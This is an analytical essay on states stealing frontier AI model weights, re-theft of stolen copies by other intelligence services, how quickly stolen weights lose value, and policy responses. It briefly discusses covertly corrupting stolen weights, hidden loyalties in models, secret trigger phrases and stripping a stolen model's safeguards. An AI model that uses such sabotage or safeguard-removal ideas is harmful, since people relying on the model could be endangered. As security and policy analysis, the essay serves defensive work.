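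A second thief would have less reason to limit its use of a stolen model than APT31 had with Jian. Careless use of a stolen exploit can get it patched for everybody, but the second thief could run the model day and night without reducing its value to the thief state or making the thief state or the laboratory suspicious.

Documents are more like weights in this respect, since a service can read them in private. But a partial theft of documents can still be useful. Ten pages out of a thousand may contain the one fact that a government wanted, and the Dutch could pass on whatever they had copied. A model will not run with only a tenth of its weights, so a second thief who lost access partway through the transfer, as often happens with hackers' servers, would have to find a way back in and hope that the same version was still there.

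Like exploits and most documents, weights lose value over time, as better models replace them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* traces more than 13 million exchanges to the Chinese developer MiniMax and reports that when Anthropic released a new model during this distillation campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A state that wanted to stay near the frontier by theft would need a fresh copy every few months, and each one would have to pass through the same relays, archives, contractors and clusters.

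## Whether another state would steal the weights, and what would follow

If one state steals a frontier model's weights, other states may then steal them from that state. Rival services already watch each other's hackers, so one of them might notice the theft. The first state may guard its copy less well than the laboratory guarded the original. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the first state would not find anything missing after a second theft.

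The published cases leave little doubt that intelligence services watch each other's hackers, but a government trying to steal a frontier model would probably use more careful hackers than most of those cases involved. Dutch surveillance of Cozy Bear is the best evidence that a small service can monitor a leading state's hacking team.

How well a state that steals a model guards its copy depends on what it wants the model for. A copy that a few officials use in one building is fairly safe, but most of the benefits that would justify such an expensive theft require wide use, which means more copies in more places.

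Several services could also steal the weights from the first thief. Suppose five services each have a 10% chance of getting a copy out of the thief state's networks. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least one service succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. In practice they would be correlated, because a contractor with poor security is vulnerable to all five. Correlation lowers the chance that at least one succeeds but raises the chance that several do. The 10% is illustrative, since nobody has the data to estimate it.

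The argument also depends on two assumptions that are easier to attack. It assumes that another state wants the weights enough to risk its access to the thief state's networks, and that the thief state is a better source than the laboratory or a free download.

### The laboratory may be the easier target

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to one summary of the report, two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below level 3 of RAND's five security levels (Faisal, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, 2026). Level 3 should stop criminals but not skilled government hackers. Another summary puts both companies below level 3 (Mehta, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, 2026). In July a security startup called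 Hacktron had shown how a breach might look in practice by taking over two OpenAI employees' accounts (Harjas, *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, 2026).

A state that can steal the weights from the laboratory does not need to wait for someone else to steal them first. For now, this is probably the best reason to doubt that re-theft would add much to the danger.

Some services might still prefer the thief state's copy. One that was already inside the thief state's network would need little extra work to take it. An American ally might hesitate to hack an American company but feel free to copy a file from a Chinese server. Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?*, an undated essay that he describes as hastily written, suggests that laboratories would tighten their security after a theft, leaving attackers perhaps only one chance. If so, a state that tried later would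 find the thief's copy easier to reach than the laboratory's. Better security at the laboratories therefore makes a first theft less likely but makes any stolen copy more attractive to everyone else.

It is also unclear how far into the thief state's networks a second thief would get. Most documented cases of fourth-party collection reached relays, staging servers or hackers' own computers, not the archives where a service keeps its most valuable material. A second thief would have its best chance once the thief state was running the model, but reaching the systems that run it takes time. Turla took four or five months to get from the Pakistani group's servers to the computers of that group's operators. At that pace, a second thief could eventually reach the weights, but they would be worth less by then.

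### Computers and free alternatives

Few states have enough advanced chips to run a frontier model at scale, but an intelligence service can do a lot with a few servers. At RAND's 2024 estimate of less than half a cent per thousand tokens, a service could produce a billion tokens, or about 750 million words, for under $5,000 a day. Today's best models may cost more to run, but hardly enough to stop a government that wants to analyse documents or look for flaws in software.

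The shortage of chips matters much more to a state that wants to run thousands of copies at once or use the model for AI research, which also needs computers for experiments. The shortage also makes it hard to earn money from a stolen model. Banerjee thinks a state such as Russia could not compete with OpenAI's prices.

The thief state could instead sell the weights to other governments. Banerjee imagines buyers paying more than $100 million, though he doubts the weights would be worth that much. He assumes that only countries competing in AI would want them. A sale would spread the model without a second theft.

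His main reason for doubt is that anyone can download models nearly as good. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a single index of test scores to measure how far open-weight models trail proprietary ones. For each open-weight model, he counted the days from when a publicly available proprietary model first matched its score to when its developer published the weights. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because another 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

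Other measurements give longer delays. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an average gap of four months in 2026 on its own capabilities index. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train their models on public questions, deliberately or not, so the private tests are probably the better guide. On hacking skills, the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, is six to seven months behind, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

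A stolen copy of a model that the public can already use therefore has an advantage over downloadable models for perhaps two to ten months. A second thief has a shorter advantage, since the first theft and the search of the first thief's network both take time. If the whole process took six months, the second thief might have been able to download an equally good model instead.

Open-weight models can already do some of the work a service might want stolen weights for. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026), GLM-5.3 wrote working one-click exploits for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each, using security fixes that the developers had published but not yet shipped to users.

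### How fast stolen weights age

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the time horizon of frontier models on METR's tasks, which are mostly about software, doubles about every 3.6 months. A stolen copy that nobody improves for *t* months therefore falls behind by a factor of 2^(*t*/3.6), or about ten after a year. If the frontier were at 27 hours on the day of the theft, which is the most that METR has found for public models on its new and harder tasks, a year later it would be at about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, while the copy would still be at 27 hours.

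The result depends heavily on the doubling time. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which also used METR's data, put the doubling time of closed models at 5.5 months.

| Age of the copy | Frontier's lead if task length doubles every 3.6 months | If it doubles every 5.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 1.5 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 2.1 times |
| 12 months | 10 times | 4.5 times |
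| 18 months | 32 times | 10 times |

Others have questioned METR's measurements themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the trend, allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, which for the 3.6-month figure would put the yearly growth factor between about 8 and 13. The task lengths were much less certain. An error as large as the usual difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

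Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that multiplying the length of a task by the same factor does not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take half an hour, so a model can get from three minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours. Outside that range, difficulty rises steadily each time the length is multiplied. Frontier models are now well past half an hour, so a tenfold gap in task length is probably large, if the pattern holds for tasks lasting weeks.

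Naam (2026) raises a more basic objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He compared forecasts built on METR's measurements with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own work. Extending METR's trend to 1 September 2026 gave him a task length of 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. If real work is the better measure, a stolen model becomes outdated more slowly than the table suggests, but it is also less useful to begin with.

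Even on METR's figures, the stolen copy does not get worse with age. Whether its age matters depends on whom the thief is competing with. A service could still use it to summarise intercepted messages just as well after a year, but one trying to break into networks may find that defenders have used newer models to fix the flaws that the stolen one can find.

The calculation also assumes that nobody improves the copy, but a state with good engineers and enough chips could continue to train it. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites a METR estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Faster progress at the frontier makes a stolen copy outdated sooner, but a state that can use the same kind of model for its own research could also improve its copy faster.

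### Restricted and unreleased models

Comparisons with open-weight models cover only models the public can use. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A thief who takes a private model gains a lead equal to the time until the laboratory would have released it, plus the usual delay before an open-weight equivalent appears.

Claude Mythos Preview shows how much this can matter. The model was so good at hacking that in April 2026 Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software. Two months later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but showed no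 clear practical gain in finding them.

A state that stole Mythos Preview in April would have had it for two months before its rivals could buy access to anything similar. It would then have kept an advantage over users of open-weight models for some months more, and it could have removed the model's safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that someone who steals a closed model has none of the developer's commercial, legal or reputational reasons for caution.

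Distillation cannot replace theft for an unreleased model, because the copier needs to be able to question the model. The NSA, CISA and FBI describe distillation as the core of the accused Chinese companies' development strategy. It gives those companies a cheaper way to catch up with released models, so the most obvious reason to steal is to get unreleased ones.

Banerjee imagines an OpenAI model that makes AI research five times faster and that the company uses only internally. A lagging country that stole it could speed up its own research by the same amount. This is optimistic, because generating ideas faster is of limited use without computers to test them on. But even a six-month-old copy of such a model would be worth stealing from the first thief.

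### Which states would still gain

The United States has the least to gain from copying the weights, because most frontier laboratories are American and its government can usually buy or demand access to their models. If it found a stolen copy, it would mainly learn that a laboratory had a leak.

China has strong developers, and its open-weight models are about three months behind the frontier, so it would gain little from stealing a released model. An unreleased one could be very valuable, because China has the engineers and chips to build on it. China is also the most likely to steal the weights first, so other services would probably look for a stolen copy there.

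Russia is the strongest candidate for a second thief. Turla has taken access, files and tools from both Iranian and Pakistani hackers, and there is no reason to think the FSB would treat a Chinese operation as out of bounds if it could get in. Russia's lack of chips would limit how much it could use the model, but modest use would be enough for hacking Ukraine's networks or sorting stolen documents. Iran and North Korea would have similar reasons to want a restricted model, though there is much less public evidence that they can collect from other services.

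American allies are harder to predict. Britain, the Netherlands and Israel have the skill to steal the weights, but little reason to do so as long as they can buy access to the best models. That would change if American companies or the US government denied them the strongest models. An ally that then found such a model on a rival's server would have to choose between copying it and gaining a capability it could not otherwise get, or warning the Americans and earning much gratitude.

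### What a service that finds stolen weights could do

Copying the weights gives the service the model, but the transfer is large and may expose the service's access. The service also cannot be sure what it has copied, because the first thief may have retrained the model or another intruder may have tampered with it, and the service has no original to compare it with. Banerjee mentions that a developer can train a model to respond in a special way to a secret phrase, so that the developer can recognise the model if a thief offers it to the public. The service would not know the phrase, but the developer could use it to identify the service's copy too.

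Warning the owner can do less here than it did in 2014, when the Dutch told the Americans where Cozy Bear's servers were. The State Department could cut the hackers off, but a laboratory cannot recall stolen weights or change them as it would a password. The warning can still help the laboratory find the leak before it loses the next model. If the stolen model is good at hacking, the warning also lets software makers and governments fix vulnerabilities faster. To protect its source, the service that discovered the theft can tell the laboratory just enough to search its own records for it.

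If the service tells nobody, it keeps its access and can learn what the thief state does with the model. The NSA did this with documents stolen from the UN. But the laboratory may then lose each new model through the same security flaw. If the service belongs to an ally and the owner later finds out, the silence could do lasting damage to the relationship.

Deleting the stolen copy makes sense only if no other copy exists. This might be true for a few hours on a staging server, before the file reaches the thief state's own network. After that, the thief state would restore the model from a backup and look for the intruder, who would have lost access without achieving anything.

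Corrupting the copy would be harder for the thief state to notice. A service could alter the weights so that the model made subtle mistakes, much as the fast16 tool altered engineering calculations. A careful thief state could detect the change by comparing the file's checksum, a short number that changes if any part of the file changes, with that of the archived version. If it didn't check, the mistakes might spread further than the service intended. Other thieves could take the damaged copy, and the thief state might use it to control weapons or a power grid, where errors could kill people.

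*AI Integrity* (2026), a study of sabotage and hidden loyalties in AI models, considers states the most likely to attempt such attacks. It argues that the risk of being identified deters them, because identification brings diplomatic damage and retaliation. This risk would deter a state less if the target were a model that another state had stolen, because the thief could hardly complain in public without admitting that it had the model. The thief could still retaliate in secret.

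Saying nothing is usually the least risky choice for the service, whether or not it also takes a copy. Warning the owner appeals mainly to the owner's government and allies.

### What strategy papers say about theft and sabotage

The best-known proposal for states to interfere with each other's AI projects is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. They argue that, as with nuclear deterrence, if one state tries to monopolize the most powerful AI, its rivals can sabotage the project, and this threat should deter every state from trying.

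*Superintelligence Strategy* describes how a state might escalate against a rival's AI project. Intelligence agencies first learn about the project. Insiders can then tamper with the weights, the training data or the chip factories, while hackers covertly degrade the training so that the finished model performs poorly. The paper compares this with Stuxnet. If sabotage fails, some leaders may consider attacks on data centres, which the paper considers probably unnecessary, or broader hostilities.

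In this sequence, states use espionage to find out what to sabotage. But a spy with enough access to tamper with a model's weights can often copy them too. A state deciding whether to sabotage a rival's model, especially one the rival stole, will be tempted to copy it first.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) raises several doubts about what it calls the "Threat of Sabotage" regime. Deterrence needs red lines that others can monitor and a threat that the other side believes. Governments may be too slow to develop the means of sabotage, and leaders may be unwilling to use them or unable to repeat the attack. Security would also have to be strong enough to keep the models from non-state groups, but weak enough for rival states to watch and sabotage each other's projects.

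That last condition is worse than the paper suggests. If security is weak enough for several states to sabotage a project, some of them can probably steal its weights too, and each stolen copy then sits in another network that rivals are trying to enter. Theft requires copying out a very large file, whereas sabotage may require sending in only a small program, so limits on outgoing data could stop theft without stopping sabotage.

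In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, Chinese spies steal the weights of the strongest model of a fictional American company, OpenBrain, in early 2027. The president approves cyberattacks on the Chinese project in response, but they do little damage because China has gathered much of its computing power at an isolated and heavily protected site. China guards its copy well and no third service takes it, though only the two countries' projects matter to the plot. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues, who include some of the scenario's creators, judged that AI was speeding up research about five months ahead of the scenario's timetable, if METR's estimates are right.

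These accounts all describe theft or sabotage between an AI project and a hostile state, and they hardly discuss who might steal from the thief. Banerjee comes closest when he suggests that a thief might sell the weights to other governments. The omission is understandable, since a single theft by China would upset most of the plans in these accounts. But it leads them to treat the number of states with a given model as the first thief's decision.

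### Preventing the first theft, watching the thief and agreeing when to warn

A laboratory cannot protect a copy of its weights once another state has it, so its own security matters most. Harjas draws the strictest conclusion, that America should not let its laboratories push the frontier until they can withstand state hackers, because the theft of an automated researcher would erase the lead they need to make AI safe. For released models, their lead over the best Chinese open-weight model is already only about three months. The argument is stronger for models that laboratories keep to themselves, which would also do the most harm if they were stolen, or stolen again from the first thief.

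The laboratories' governments can also use their access to rival hackers to detect thefts. A service that watches a thief state's staging servers might find a stolen model before the laboratory knows it is gone, just as the NSA came upon the UN's documents. The service would have to know what to look for, so a laboratory could give its government a few traces that identify the model, such as file sizes, checksums of its pieces, and hidden marks or phrases. The NSA's operators recognised other hackers in much the same way, from a handful of file names. Encryption would hide most of these traces on a staging server, but not on a machine that runs the model. The thief would have reason to steal this list too, because it would show which traces to change.

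A warning that weights have been stolen has to reach the laboratory quickly. On METR's trend, the length of tasks that frontier models can complete more than triples in six months, so a warning that takes half a year concerns an old model. By then, its main value is in helping the laboratory learn how the thief got in.

*AI Security Priorities* proposes that the United States decide in advance how to respond to a theft of weights, for example with sanctions. It suggests a detailed, largely classified plan to guide the agencies and a short, deliberately less specific public statement to influence adversaries. Evidence of a theft might come from access that the government cannot reveal, as with the Russian memos that the Dutch passed on. A public commitment to punish thieves could then force officials to choose between protecting their source and keeping their credibility, which is a good reason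 to keep the public statement vague.

The plan could also cover what an agency must do when it finds stolen weights, whoever first stole them. The American government already has a similar procedure for software flaws, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which agencies weigh whether to tell the maker about a flaw or keep it for spying. Decisions about stolen weights are more urgent, and the laboratory's staff may have no security clearance, so the agencies would need to decide beforehand whom to tell and how much. Allies would also need an agreement, and the hardest question would be whether a service that finds another country's model may keep a copy.
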